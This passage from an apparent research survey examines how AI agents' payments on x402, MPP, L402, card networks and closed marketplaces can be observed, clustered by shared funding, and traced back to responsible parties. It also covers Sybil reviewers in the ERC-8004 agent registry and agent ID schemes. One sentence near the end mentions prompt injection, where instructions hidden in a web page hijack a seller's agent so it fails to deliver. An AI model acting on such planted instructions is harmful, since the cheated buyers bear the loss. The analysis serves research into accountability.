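The graph's shape also does not show who controls the payers. Ling and colleagues attribute 85 percent of settlements to addresses that paid themselves or others in the same suspected cluster, so some of the largest stars may contain hardly any outside customers. But they warn that an ordinary company billing its customers for each request would produce a star too.

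The researchers couldn't obtain the full list of links on Solana, so they relied on summary figures. According to these, 95.44 percent of payers sent at least 90 percent of their settlements to a single payee. This group includes everyone who paid only once, and there may be many of them, since 73 percent of payers on Base were active on just one day. But the group also made 92 percent of all Solana settlements, so one-time payers can't fully explain the concentration.

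### What contacts reveal about a payer

Most x402 payers are much like the ten indistinguishable payers of one hub in the earlier example. How much this protects them depends on how many customers the hub has. A wallet that is its provider's only customer gets no such protection, and such providers seem to be common. Ramji and colleagues found only 3,649 providers with at least two buyers in the 90 days to 21 June, compared with 50,390 providers in total over their full 157 days.

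The average of 2.7 contacts is well below 10, the level above which Romanini, Lehmann and Kivelä consider the risk to privacy high. It is also far below the average of about 13 shared contacts that an observer would need to match every participant in two graphs of this size. The theory behind both thresholds assumes random graphs, which the x402 graph is not, but the gap is large.

Some participants differ from the average, and their contacts are the most likely to be distinctive. About 10,400 payers on Solana spread their payments more widely than the rest. On Base, each of the 94 addresses in the densest part of the graph has links to at least 58 of the others. The 95.44 percent figure overstates how many wallets look alike, because a wallet that makes 95 payments to a popular hub and five to obscure sellers counts as a single-payee wallet even though those five payments might make it unique.

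An observer can't recognise a participant who doesn't come back. Ramji and colleagues saw 136,646 buyers in the 90 days to 21 June, and only 3,656 of them paid anyone again in the next 30 days. Some of the others may have continued under new addresses, but many gave an observer very little to recognise them by, since 51 percent of buyer–provider pairs had only one payment between them.

Contacts do carry some information about the buyers who return. Of these buyers, 813 later paid an established provider they had not used before. One version of the Anduin rating system, based on what a buyer's fellow customers pay for, ranked that provider first for 23.6 percent of the 813, from lists averaging 381 candidates. This would have been impossible if every buyer's contacts had looked alike, although predicting a purchase is not the same as identifying a wallet.

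The public record also contains amounts and times. Amounts may not help much in linking wallets, because five prices account for 93 percent of settlements on Solana. Times vary more. Ling and colleagues found that payers of advertised services tended to have a daily rhythm, while wallets in suspected clusters mostly paid around the clock. Telling these two groups apart is much easier than picking out one wallet among thousands. Nobody appears to have tested whether individual x402 payers can be recognised after they change address. Creţu, Monti and colleagues ran a test of this kind on phone records.

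### How much of the traffic comes from agents

Many x402 wallets may not belong to AI agents. For TRM Labs, which sells blockchain tracing, Hodge (2026) estimated the agents' share in *Who's Actually Paying?*. Hodge started with $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025, then removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This left $25.62 million of likely commerce.

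Two tests then sorted the payers. The permissive test counted a payer as an agent if a facilitator had submitted its payments, the average payment was under a dollar and the amounts varied. The strict test also required the pattern to last for months, and the payer to have either registered in ERC-8004 or paid more than one seller. Agents accounted for 7.5 percent of the commerce (about $1.9 million) under the permissive test and 0.6 percent (about $150,000) under the strict test.

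A scheduled script and an agent leave the same record, so both tests rely on guesswork. Hodge assumes that an agent tries different services at different prices, while a script keeps buying the same thing. An agent that buys one weather forecast every morning at a fixed price would therefore fail both tests, and Hodge acknowledges that many agents may work like this. Ling and colleagues likewise regard small, fixed, repeated payments as normal for a genuine agent. Conversely, a script that buys from two sellers for several months at varying prices would pass even the strict test.

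The true share could therefore be above 7.5 percent or below 0.6 percent. The two figures come from two different definitions, and nobody has a list of known agents to check either against. TRM Labs has a commercial interest in Hodge's conclusion that agent payments need better monitoring, though a low estimate of their number does little to serve that interest.

If the estimate is roughly right, most of the money in the x402 graph comes from ordinary automation, and payments by actual agents could form a different shape. The wallets that pass the strict test can't show whether they do, because paying more than one seller is one way to pass.

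Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, built a graph more closely connected to agents, though not to their purchases. They took the addresses that owned registered ERC-8004 agents on Ethereum between January and August 2026 and looked for transfers of ether, Ethereum's own currency, among them. Only 1,055 of the 9,163 owners had any such transfers. The graph has 1,628 links and 137 separate pieces, the largest with 213 owners.

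In this graph, 41 percent of the links have a return link, compared with about 2.5 percent on Base. The return links could mean that agents' owners trade with one another, or that people move money between their own addresses, a possibility Zhang and colleagues did not try to rule out. They use the transfers as a stand-in for agent payments, but nothing shows that agents made them. The graph still suggests that agent commerce could take shapes other than the stars on Base. It is far smaller than the x402 graph but still sparse, with about three links per owner.

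### Who can see which payments

Whether agents' payments are easy to observe depends on how they pay and who is looking.

| Way of paying | What the public sees | Who sees more |
|---|---|---|
| x402, settled per purchase | Payer, recipient, amount and time | The seller and the facilitator also see what the agent asked for |
| MPP session | The opening, settling and closing of the session | Whoever meters the use in between |
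| L402, over Lightning | No individual payments | The seller sees the request, and nodes on the route see the amount and their own neighbours |
| Card network | Nothing | The card network, the card's issuer and the merchant |
| Closed marketplace | Nothing, unless the operator publishes it | The operator sees offers, messages and deals |

Facilitators see more information about x402 payments than the public does. According to Wang and colleagues, a seller's server sends the facilitator the web address of the purchased resource as well as the signed authorisation. Stantchev (2026) adds in *Hardening x402* that a payment can carry a description and a reason in plain text, and that any of these fields may contain a customer's name or email address. Stantchev used 2,000 invented examples, which can't show how often this happens in real payments. Sellers and facilitators don't advertise how long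 they keep the information.

This view is also concentrated in a few companies. Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators that together handled 99 percent of x402 transactions, and Coinbase alone submitted 64 percent of the Base settlements in Ling and colleagues' data. The public sees a wallet pay a hub, but the facilitator can also see which of the hub's services the wallet bought. The facilitator may therefore be able to distinguish two customers of the same hub who look identical on the blockchain.

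MPP, a competing protocol from Stripe and Tempo, supports two kinds of payment. Dune's *Agentic payments*, the documentation for a blockchain data service, calls them charges and sessions. Each charge is recorded on the blockchain individually. In a session, the agent sets money aside on the blockchain and then uses a service repeatedly, while its use is metered off the blockchain. The blockchain shows only the session's opening, settlement and close, much as it does for a Lightning channel. The amounts are still small. Ramji and colleagues put MPP's volume at about $270,000, against $6.1 million for x402.

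Card payments are the least visible to outsiders, but the easiest to connect to a customer. Mastercard's *Agentic Commerce* describes a framework that requires agents to be registered and verified before they make any payment on the network. In June 2026 Mastercard introduced a separate service for very small, very frequent payments between machines, which also run over its network. Visa gives merchants a directory and a protocol for recognising verified agents. In both systems the card issuer knows the cardholder, so identifying the payer does not require a payment graph. Published figures are scarce. Visa reported in December 2025 that agents had completed "hundreds" of transactions, but did not say who had paid whom.

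### Agents that pay over Lightning

L402 uses the same web status code as x402 but takes payment over Lightning. Lightning Labs' *The Future Is Now* (2026) presents it as a way for agents to pay for a service and prove their right to use it "with no signup, no API key". The exchange is like an x402 purchase, except that the agent pays before repeating its request with a token that shows it is entitled to the data. Lightning Labs' *L402* documentation says the protocol was built with trade between agents in mind.

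Lightning payments stay off the ledger, so an outsider could graph L402 customers only with records from the sellers or the forwarding nodes. The forwarding nodes' records wouldn't show which web request a payment was for, but the seller can see the request and could recognise an agent that reused a token.

The only measurement of L402 seems to be Alby's *402, Charted*, which counts services for sale. It used an index of paid web services and found 1,201 L402 endpoints (web addresses where software can request a particular service) in June 2026, up from 94 in February. Only 29 providers offered them, fewer than in March. x402 had 985 providers and 96.5 percent of all endpoints in the index. Alby sells Lightning tools and hopes L402 will spread, so it has no obvious reason to understate L402's share.

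These figures don't measure how many agents buy through L402 or how often. An endpoint may have no customers, as the x402 catalogue showed. It is therefore unknown whether L402 customers cluster around a few sellers as x402 payers do.

### Closed marketplaces

In a closed marketplace the operator can observe everything, even if no payment is public. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a small example with published results. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each an AI agent with a $100 budget to trade personal belongings on their behalf. The agents negotiated for a week on the company's Slack without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

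This graph is small and, at least for Anthropic, easy to observe. Singling out one of 69 agents takes about six bits of information, compared with 19 for the payers on Base. Each agent took part in 5.4 deals on average, and any agent could both buy and sell, so the graph did not have to be a star. Anthropic had no use for the graph, because it had assigned every agent to a named employee and could read the negotiations.

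The published account of Project Deal gives outsiders totals, prices and a few sample conversations, but not the full list of who traded with whom. A commercial marketplace could keep its records just as private, and a cheated customer would then have to ask the operator for them. Project Deal was also an experiment among colleagues who had nothing to gain from hiding behind a second agent. No comparable figures seem to exist for a marketplace whose members are strangers.

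## Grouping agents' wallets by shared funding

Most results on Bitcoin and Lightning start from co-spending. x402 payments don't provide this evidence, so researchers group agents' wallets mainly by who funded them. In two large studies in 2026, Ling and colleagues grouped the wallets that pay through x402, and Xiong and colleagues grouped the wallets that review agents in the ERC-8004 registry. The two teams disagree about what shared funding proves.

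### From shared inputs to shared funders

A stablecoin works more like a bank account than like Bitcoin. Its program keeps a table of balances, and each payment lowers one balance and raises another. Suppose Ana's agent holds 3 dollars in one wallet and 4 in another, and owes a seller 6. With bitcoins, it could spend from both addresses in one transaction and sign for each. In Kim and colleagues' standard for stablecoin transfers, an authorisation has only one payer, one recipient and one signature. The agent must therefore top up one wallet from the other before it pays, and on the blockchain the top-up looks like any other transfer. The payment also creates no change output to trace, because the unspent dollar stays in the wallet.

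The standard lets someone put several authorisations into one transaction, which resembles co-spending. But each payer signs separately and the facilitator decides what to submit together, so the grouping is not evidence of who controls the payers. Such grouping is also rare. Ling and colleagues found an average of 1.015 settlements per transaction.

A new wallet starts empty, and somebody has to fund it. If one address funded fifty wallets, an analyst may infer that one party controls all fifty. This is weaker evidence than co-spending, because anyone who knows a wallet's address can send money to it, while spending from two Bitcoin addresses in one transaction takes both keys or the cooperation of whoever holds them.

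Analysts grouped Ethereum wallets by shared funding before AI agents had wallets. Some projects reward early users with free tokens, called an airdrop, and some people open many wallets to collect the reward repeatedly. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier detection methods that grouped wallets by where their money came from and went. These methods needed a second step to remove wallets that behaved very differently from the rest of their group.

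Deposits to an exchange can be more revealing than withdrawals, because an exchange can pay many customers from one wallet but creates a separate deposit address for each customer. Two wallets that send money to the same deposit address therefore probably belong to the same customer. *Tutela* (2022), a privacy tool for Ethereum users, links wallets this way. The main uncertainty is whether an address really is a deposit address, which is inferred from how soon, and in what amount, it passes money on to the exchange.

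The two 2026 studies trace different currencies. Most actions on these blockchains cost a fee in the network's own currency, such as ether, so a wallet can't post a review until someone sends it some. Xiong and colleagues looked for whoever first sent each wallet that currency. An x402 payer may never need ether, so Ling and colleagues traced stablecoins instead.

### Clusters of payers on Base

Ling and colleagues started from the hubs that receive most x402 payments and looked up who had funded each hub's payers. If the payers traced back to one "bespoke" funder, they put the funder, the payers and the hub in one cluster. A funder counts as bespoke if nearly all the addresses it sends money to belong to that one group. Exchanges, bridges between blockchains and similar services send money to addresses all over the network, so they don't count as bespoke and are never used to link wallets.

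A second rule links wallets whose addresses end in the same few characters. Addresses look random, so a batch with the same ending suggests that somebody kept generating keys until the pattern appeared.

The largest cluster surrounds a hub called lnpay. Its funder sent each of 337 wallets either $50 or $40. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to the hub and none to any outside seller. The hub took in $415,765 and returned 98.34 percent of it to the funder.

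Using these clusters, the researchers sorted every settlement on Base into three tiers.

| Tier | What the blockchain shows | Share of settlements | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | The payer and recipient are one address, or no money ever leaves their cluster | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal | The payer and recipient are in one linked cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% |
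| Unattributed | The recipient is outside the payer's cluster, or the payer has no cluster | 15.02% | 29.09% |

The fictitious tier hardly depends on linking. Wallets that paid themselves account for 20.13 of its 21.20 percentage points, and these payments can be identified without a heuristic because the sender and recipient are the same address. Almost all of them came from three wallets in November 2025. The rest of the tier consists of four closed clusters, whose hubs moved $779,489 without any of it reaching anyone outside. Clusters that sent any money outside, such as lnpay's, went into the internal tier.

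The internal tier is three times as large, and it depends on linking entirely. If the clusters are wrong, so is this figure.

An unattributed payment isn't necessarily genuine, because the payer and seller may have the same owner without sharing a funder that the rules could detect. Of the $12.8 million in this tier, only $187,861 went to services in Coinbase's catalogue, though some of the other recipients may be legitimate services that aren't listed there.

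The unattributed tier also contains about 457,400 payers, or 93 percent of the total. Shared funding therefore accounts for most of the payments but leaves most payers ungrouped, so an x402 wallet picked at random probably belongs to no cluster.

### From 112 payers to three

Ling and colleagues found that the number of payers needed to account for more than half of all settlements falls from 112 to 3 when each cluster is counted as one payer. The three are lnpay (23.08 percent of settlements), the hub t54 (21.74 percent), and the cluster behind the November self-payments (20.13 percent). The names lnpay and t54 come from catalogue entries that the hubs published under their own web domains.

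The last of the three is a group of three wallets. They received their first money from two exchanges, Binance and Gate, and the researchers treat them as one campaign because all three stopped within the same two seconds. If each wallet had a different owner, the result would still be 3, because the busiest wallet must have made at least a third of the group's payments. That is at least about 6.6 percent of all settlements, which is enough to bring the combined share of lnpay, t54 and that wallet above half.

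The result depends much more on whether lnpay and t54 are each one payer. The paper is inconsistent about this: it presents 3 as the number of operators behind the wallets, yet it defines the internal tier with the warning "We do not claim the cluster is one controlling entity". If a cluster is a company holding wallets for hundreds of customers, the count of 3 includes that company once, although many more people may have decided to make the payments.

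Public websites rank x402 services by how many payments they complete, which gives services a motive to manufacture payments. The facilitator covers the network fees, and all but $6,917 of the money that passed through lnpay's hub went back to its funder, so 31.6 million settlements cost very little. The largest lasting fall in settlements began on January 1, 2026, the day the dominant facilitator began charging a fee per settlement. This fits the idea that much of the activity existed only because it was free, although some large clusters also wound down that month.

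### How far the internal share could fall

The fictitious and internal tiers together make up 84.98 percent of settlements. To test this figure, Ling and colleagues checked which clusters had evidence beyond a shared funder. The three largest did, and they contain 51.18 percent of all settlements. At lnpay, the money returned to the funder. At t54, 70.33 percent of payers made their first payment on the same day, and the hub advertises itself under its own domain. At ainalyst, the hub got its money back 16 seconds after funding a payer.

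The remaining internal clusters, with at most 12.60 percent of settlements, may have no link other than the shared funder. Treating them all as independent lowers the total from 84.98 to 72.38 percent, and the researchers report these figures as a range. Removing only lnpay from the full total leaves 61.90 percent, and removing only t54's cluster leaves 63.37 percent.

The range assumes that the researchers are right about the three largest clusters. If all three were excluded, the total would be 33.80 percent. The extra evidence is also stronger for some clusters than for others. Money returning to its source within seconds is hard to explain as ordinary shopping, but honest shops also advertise under their own domains, and a new platform's customers might all start on launch day. The case against t54 is therefore weaker than the case against the other two, although the robustness test treats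 all three alike.

### Reviewers with a common first funder

Xiong and colleagues grouped reviewers by shared funding. An owner who gets around the registry's ban on self-review needs a new wallet, and somebody must send it money for fees. They looked up the first address to send each reviewer the network's own currency, then traced that funder's first funder, and so on. If A first funded B and B first funded C, then B and C both belong to A's group. They also merged groups across blockchains when the same address had funded reviewers on more than one.

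The data run to May 13, 2026, and cover Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain (BSC), a blockchain associated with the exchange Binance. The table shows how many reviewers shared a first funder and what happens when their reviews are left out.

| Blockchain | Reviewers | Share flagged | Share of reviews they wrote | Rated agents left with no reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 73.6% | 37.3% | 15.5% |
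| BSC | 76 | 59.2% | 95.7% | 72.3% |
| Base | 3,073 | 90.6% | 94.7% | 89.4% |

The researchers call the flagged reviewers Sybils, meaning identities that one party created to look like many parties. They cite the reviewers' behavior as evidence. In one Ethereum group, nine wallets wrote 90 reviews of three agents, and 89 percent of those reviews gave a score of 100. The figures imply that each wallet reviewed all three agents, usually several times.

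On BSC, 20 wallets that shared a funder posted 21,863 reviews, about three quarters of the reviews on that blockchain. They posted 6,295 of them in a single 24-hour period, and 73 percent of the scores they gave were exactly 70.

The clearest case of coordination is on Base, where 80 wallets each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them never made another transaction. Independent customers are very unlikely to have done this. The main rule, which groups wallets by first funder, missed these wallets because their first money came through a smart contract (a program on the blockchain), and the rule ignores funders of that kind. The researchers found the group by tracing who had operated the contract.

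The behaviour is strong evidence against the groups where it was observed, and those groups account for most of the reviews on BSC. It is much weaker evidence about the other flagged reviewers. The two case studies that rely on the first-funder rule cover 29 of the more than 3,000 wallets the rule flagged. The paper also reports repetitive scoring in the largest groups, but doesn't compare them with reviewers who share no funder.

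On Ethereum, the flagged reviewers wrote about 2.5 reviews each, compared with about 12 for the other reviewers. Disposable accounts would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary people who tried the registry once or twice.

A correctly identified group may still not be promoting its own agents, because the rule links reviewers to one another, not to the owners of the agents they reviewed. For agents that also had unflagged reviews, the flagged reviews raised the typical score by 7.0 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 10.3 points on BSC and 9.0 on Base. A competitor might want to lower scores, and a service that automatically tests every agent might lower them without any bad intent.

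### Exchanges and custodial platforms

An exchange may be the first funder of thousands of strangers. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts as first funders because they regard them as shared infrastructure, but they keep ordinary accounts, which exchanges generally use to pay withdrawals. Neither the paper nor its appendices mention exchanges as funders. The rule may therefore have flagged people whose only connection is that they bought their first ether at the same exchange.

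This could matter a great deal, because the rule flags any reviewer who shares a funder with even one other reviewer. Suppose 300 of Ethereum's 618 reviewers had independently withdrawn their first ether from one of ten exchange wallets, chosen at random. Each of them would almost certainly share a wallet with another reviewer, so the rule would flag all 300. Nobody has published how many of the flagged groups were funded from an exchange.

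Payment evidence also raises the possibility that the rule flagged real customers. On Base, 770 reviews claimed proof of payment, and the rule flagged 92.6 percent of them, the same rate as for reviews with no proof. The researchers conclude that the claims are worthless because anybody can fill in the field. But they also traced the payment numbers in 669 reviews to settlements, all but one paid into a single platform's escrow account, so at least roughly 600 of the flagged reviews cite a payment that took place. A coordinated group could have made those payments itself or cited someone else's. The payments could also have come from unrelated customers whose wallets one platform had funded.

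Ling and colleagues don't accept common funding alone as proof that one party controls a group of wallets, mainly because custodial platforms hold wallets for many customers' agents and top them up from one treasury. On the blockchain, such a platform and a group of fake customers both look like one funder with many payers.

New products may make this pattern more common. Papper's *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* describes a planned service in which a customer's main wallet funds separate wallets for its agents. One suggested use is to give every employee $100 a week to spend on AI. If each of these wallets had its own blockchain address, a firm with 500 employees would appear as one funder with 500 payers. The firm would control the money, but each employee would decide how to spend their share.

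The bespoke-funder test handles exchanges better than custodial platforms. An exchange's customers spend in many places, so the exchange fails the test and its customers stay separate. A platform's customers might all pay through the platform's own hub, in which case the test would group them. lnpay may be such a platform. Ling and colleagues cite lnpay's own product page for their claim that funding many agents from one treasury is ordinary and legitimate.

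Ling and colleagues argue that it is still suspicious when a seller's income returns to whoever funded the buyers, because a facilitator only passes payments on to the seller and has no reason to send them back. But a custodial platform might be both the funder and the seller. For instance, its customers could pay it by card while it used the blockchain only to record how much each agent had consumed. Ling and colleagues accept that real demand could lie behind an internal cluster, but they compare its settlements to entries in a payment company's internal ledger, which nobody would count as sales to independent merchants.

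Their central claim can therefore still hold if a cluster turns out to be a custodial platform, because they claim only that the money stayed within a linked group. The claim about reviewers fails in that case, because 20 customers of one platform may hold 20 independent opinions, and calling them Sybils is wrong. Xiong and colleagues make the stronger claim about control and describe fewer safeguards against this mistake. Their percentages are good evidence of how many reviewers share a first funder, but they don't measure how many are fake.

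The harm from wrongly linking customers' wallets depends on what a marketplace does with the result. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each funder or cluster on an agent's score. If a link is wrong, some honest customers lose part of their influence. Banning them or accusing them of fraud would do them much more harm.

### Signals that honest agents also produce

Investigators of fake trading and fake accounts normally look for signs besides funding, but agents make several of these less useful. Identical payments all day and night look suspicious when a person makes them, but software may make them in ordinary work. Investigators of fake trades also compare prices with the market, but an x402 purchase usually has no order book or competing bid for comparison.

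A short lifespan can also be a misleading sign that a wallet is fake. Only about 2 percent of the suspected payers, those in the fictitious and internal tiers, were active on just one day, compared with 73 percent of all payers. A rule that treated one-day wallets as fake would therefore have flagged mainly the wrong ones.

For this reason Ling and colleagues base their tiers on whether money reaches somebody outside the cluster. They then use timing as a separate check. For each payer with at least 50 settlements, they measured how strongly activity rose and fell over the day. The measure amounts to fitting a 24-hour wave to the payer's rate of payment:

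rate at hour *h* ≈ average rate × [1 + *A* × cos(2π(*h* − peak hour)/24)]

A wallet that pays evenly around the clock has an *A* of 0, and one that pays during only one hour each day has an *A* of about 2. The time of the peak doesn't affect *A*, so payers in different time zones are comparable. The median *A* was 0.79 for payers of advertised services that belonged to no known operator, 0.12 for payers in internal clusters and 0.08 for fictitious payers.

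The researchers summarise the difference with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen advertised-service payer has a stronger daily rhythm than a randomly chosen fictitious payer. It was 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Against payers in the internal clusters it was 0.78, partly because 7.4 percent of those payers had a very strong rhythm (*A* above 1.5). The researchers think some of these clusters may be serving real people.

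Timing therefore separates the groups fairly well but is poor evidence about a single wallet. The fictitious payer had the stronger rhythm in about one in seven comparisons, and in more than one in five against the internal clusters. An honest agent on a fixed schedule would also have a flat rhythm. The comparison excludes wallets with fewer than 50 settlements, so it doesn't cover the many that paid only once or twice.

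Exact regularity may be a slightly better clue. Real demand usually varies, so Ling and colleagues give some weight to payments made at perfectly equal intervals for long periods. They don't consider this pattern decisive either, because a scheduled agent could produce it too.

### No ground truth on control

None of these figures measures accuracy, because there is no ground truth about who controls the wallets. The AUC compares groups that the researchers defined partly by funding, and nobody has confirmed that those who pay for advertised services are genuine customers. A high AUC is encouraging because it means that funding and timing tend to agree, but it doesn't show that either one identifies a single controller.

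The closest substitute is a set of 500 payers that seven people labelled by hand for Ling and colleagues. The labellers saw a summary of each payer's behaviour and judged whether its activity looked like independent demand. They reached a clear majority view on 438 payers, judging 280 of them not to be independent. Agreement between labellers was moderate to good, at 0.651 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

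The researchers trained three models on these labels and applied them to the unattributed payers. By majority vote, the models classified 87.82 percent of those payers as behaving like manufactured ones. But the labellers relied on much the same information as the models, so if the labellers mistook ordinary automation for fakery, the models learned the same mistake. The researchers acknowledge this and keep the estimate out of their main results. The labels also concern whether demand was real, and a wallet's behaviour can look fake without revealing who controls it.

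Bitcoin's heuristics have had better tests, but co-spending failed almost completely for some services when Müller and colleagues tested it in July 2026. Shared funding is weaker evidence of control, and nobody appears to have run a comparable test of it on agents' wallets. Exchanges and custodial platforms know which customer uses which wallet, but neither of the 2026 studies had access to their records.

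## From a group of wallets to a responsible party

Even if a marketplace knew for certain that one party controlled the wallets of two fraudulent agents, it couldn't tell the cheated buyers whom to sue.

Bank controls are built around accounts and check whether an account has permission to act. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues that this is too coarse for agents, because one account can serve several agents and one agent can act for several people. Records would also have to show which agent acted, for whom, under what instructions and with what evidence, and knowing who controls a wallet provides only part of that information.

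| Question | What control of the wallet shows | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Which address paid or received money, though several agents may share it | A record connecting the payment to one agent |
| Who operated it? | That one party probably held the keys | A customer file or a verified registration |
| On whose instructions? | Nothing | A signed mandate, or logs of what the user asked for |
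| Who can answer for the harm? | Nothing | Contracts and the law, once the other facts are known |

Instructions leave the least trace. Hodge points out that no person approves an individual x402 payment, so there is no approval to examine afterwards. A seller's agent might fail to deliver because its user told it to cheat, its software broke, or somebody hid malicious instructions in a web page it read (prompt injection). The ledger would look the same in all three cases.

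### Matching a payment to a registered agent

Xiong and colleagues tried to work out which ERC-8004 agents had received x402 payments. Since owners can change an agent's declared wallet, the researchers reconstructed which agents had declared each wallet at the time of each payment. They found a clear link only when a single agent had declared the recipient's wallet, and in those cases they assigned the payment to that agent.

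The researchers left out payments to a wallet that several agents had declared, because each payment could have been for any of them. Agents probably often share a wallet because they have the same owner, since a new agent's declared wallet is its owner's address by default. Such a payment still leads to the owner's address, which may be all that a cheated buyer needs, but a marketplace that wants to suspend one faulty agent has to know which agent the payment was for.

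A buyer can also pay through an escrow account, which holds the money until the seller has done the work. All but one of the 669 payments cited in reviews on Base went to a single escrow account, which belongs to the Agent Commerce Protocol, a system agents use to hire one another.

The buyer opens a job, and the blockchain records the job's number, the client and the provider. The buyer then signs an x402 payment to the escrow account, and another entry marks the job as funded. Once the provider has done the work, the escrow sends the money, minus fees, to the provider's address.

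This breaks the trail from the buyer's payment to a registered agent in three places. All buyers pay the same account, so the recipient's address doesn't identify the seller. The payment carries no job number, and the entry that marks the job as funded doesn't refer to the payment. Finally, the provider's address may differ from the wallet the agent declared in ERC-8004. In this dataset, no provider address matched a declared wallet.

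The sellers may have used a different address for each system, so the lack of overlap doesn't mean that they were unregistered or hiding. The 669 reviews are only about half a percent of the reviews on Base, so they don't show how often buyers use escrow in general.

Escrow can also reduce the need for attribution. If a job fails or expires, the program returns the client's money, and the client doesn't have to identify the seller.

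Because of the broken trail, Xiong and colleagues also could not check whether each reviewer had paid the agent under review. Instead they checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever made an authorised USDC payment to anyone, and only 6.2 percent had. They call this test conservative because it counts reviewers who had paid some other agent. But it would miss a customer who paid from one wallet and posted the review from another.

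### Who owns a registered agent

Even a clean match leads only to a registration, whose owner is another address. Xiong and colleagues studied 173,473 registrations, many of which owners had created in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, or 48 percent of the total there, with up to 182 in a single transaction.

Some of the bulk registrations came from platforms that registered agents for other people. The researchers examined the 50 addresses on each network that received the most new registrations. One, which they associate with a platform called Nookplot, received 6,975 and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses. Another platform, Execution Market, passed 125 of its 194 registrations on to 40 addresses. Other platforms kept their registrations in a shared contract. The first owner on record may therefore be a platform that never operated the agent. The platforms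 that the researchers could identify accounted for about a fifth of the registrations in this sample.

The ledger also records later transfers, so an investigator can see which address held a registration when a payment arrived. These records may be less helpful to customers. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agent's reviews stay with its registration when the owner transfers it. Someone who buys a well-reviewed agent therefore also gets a reputation that another person earned.

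Shen and colleagues' data now run to September 1, 2026, and cover 530,266 registrations by 321,100 addresses on 16 networks. On BSC, 264,877 addresses registered an average of 1.2 agents each, while on Avalanche, 54 addresses registered about 33 each. They think the BSC pattern is consistent with people opening many wallets to collect free tokens, whereas on Avalanche a few wallets created most of the entries.

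A person with hundreds of addresses could get around a limit on registrations per address, and one person could still register dozens of agents even if every owner had to prove they were a real person. Shen and colleagues think registration fees would not stop bulk registration from one address either. That seems doubtful, since someone registering dozens of agents would pay dozens of times as much as someone registering one, though Ethereum had the third most registrations despite being by far the most expensive network.

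The two studies give quite different impressions of BSC. Ownership looks unusually even in the data of Xiong and colleagues, where the top 1 percent of wallets owned 12 percent of the agents, compared with 58.5 percent on Ethereum. But if many of those wallets belong to the same people, the figure is weak evidence that ownership is widely spread. Of the BSC agents with a usable description, 85 percent used one of two template texts. One party with thousands of wallets could have produced this pattern, but so could a popular registration tool. Shen and colleagues write that an entry provides "no evidence that the identity corresponds to a distinct operator".

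Many registrations don't describe an agent. On Ethereum, 53 percent had no link to a description file, compared with 37 percent on Base. Only 3 percent on Ethereum, 4 percent on BSC and 15 percent on Base, about 12,000 agents in total, had both a valid file and at least one declared service. The number of working agents is probably lower. The paper's abstract describes these services as live, but the classification required only that the owner had declared one.

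The files can also list an agent's registrations on other networks, which would save an analyst from inferring the link. Only 629 agents listed registrations on two or more networks, and nobody verifies these claims.

### Names from outside the registry

An investigator who wants a name has to look elsewhere, and the available sources differ greatly in quality. The nicknames and internet addresses of Lightning nodes are weak evidence of who runs them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that internet addresses may not reliably identify a particular AI agent either.

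A catalogue listing under a company's own web domain, like those that named lnpay and t54, is better evidence. Whoever controls an x402 server chooses the address that customers pay, so the listing connects a receiving wallet to a domain, but someone still has to find out who is behind the domain. Listings don't help identify payers, who have nothing to list. Xiong and colleagues also caution that a domain or description can associate an address with a project without proving that the project controls the address.

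Exchange customer records are the strongest source. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a law firm's notes of a June meeting, describes regulated crypto companies as subject to the same kinds of identity and money-laundering checks as banks. Investigators can obtain these records through legal process, as they did by subpoenaing exchanges in the Bitcoin Fog case. Binance and Gate, for example, may know who withdrew the money that first funded the three self-paying wallets.

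The exchange's customer may still not be the responsible party. The customer could have sent the money to somebody else's wallet, or could be a custodial platform, in which case the investigator needs a second set of records. A private marketplace generally can't demand any of these records without going to court. Most x402 payments are so small that few cheated buyers would find it worthwhile to go to court on their own.

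### Agents that identify themselves

A marketplace could instead ask agents to identify themselves before they trade. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it. Two sessions with the same model can behave very differently because their users ask for different things or an attacker has hijacked one of the sessions.

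The ID would combine a unique identifier with facts that might include any earlier incidents and the name of the deployer, the organisation that runs the system for its users. It could also record which instance created which, and this would help an investigator if one agent had started hundreds of others. Some facts, such as the user's identity, might be available only to the authorities.

Chan and colleagues set four conditions for trusting an ID. It must arrive unaltered, come from its claimed author and belong to the instance that presents it, and the recipient must trust the author. Encrypted connections and digital signatures can prevent alteration and forgery. A further safeguard is needed to stop an attacker from presenting a genuine ID with a different agent. Trust in the author is harder to establish for agents that people run on their own computers, because no outside deployer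 issues the ID and recipients have little reason to trust one that an operator writes for itself.

Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, and thought services should still admit agents without IDs. A payment service might limit how often such agents can transact.

An ID for the agent doesn't establish who gave it its task. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that agents often use their user's login, so an outside service can't tell that software is acting. *AI Identity* (2026) traces part of the problem to OAuth, a standard that lets one program use an account at another service without the password. Developers who use OAuth unchanged for agents have to give the agent either the user's access token or a key with very broad permissions.

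Both papers describe a token that names the user and the agent separately. A login server issues this new token after the agent presents its own credential and the user's token. A service that receives the new token can check who delegated the task and which agent carried it out.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea with a signed credential, issued by the user, that identifies the user and the agent and states what the agent may do. A seller could then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent acting for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the purchase.

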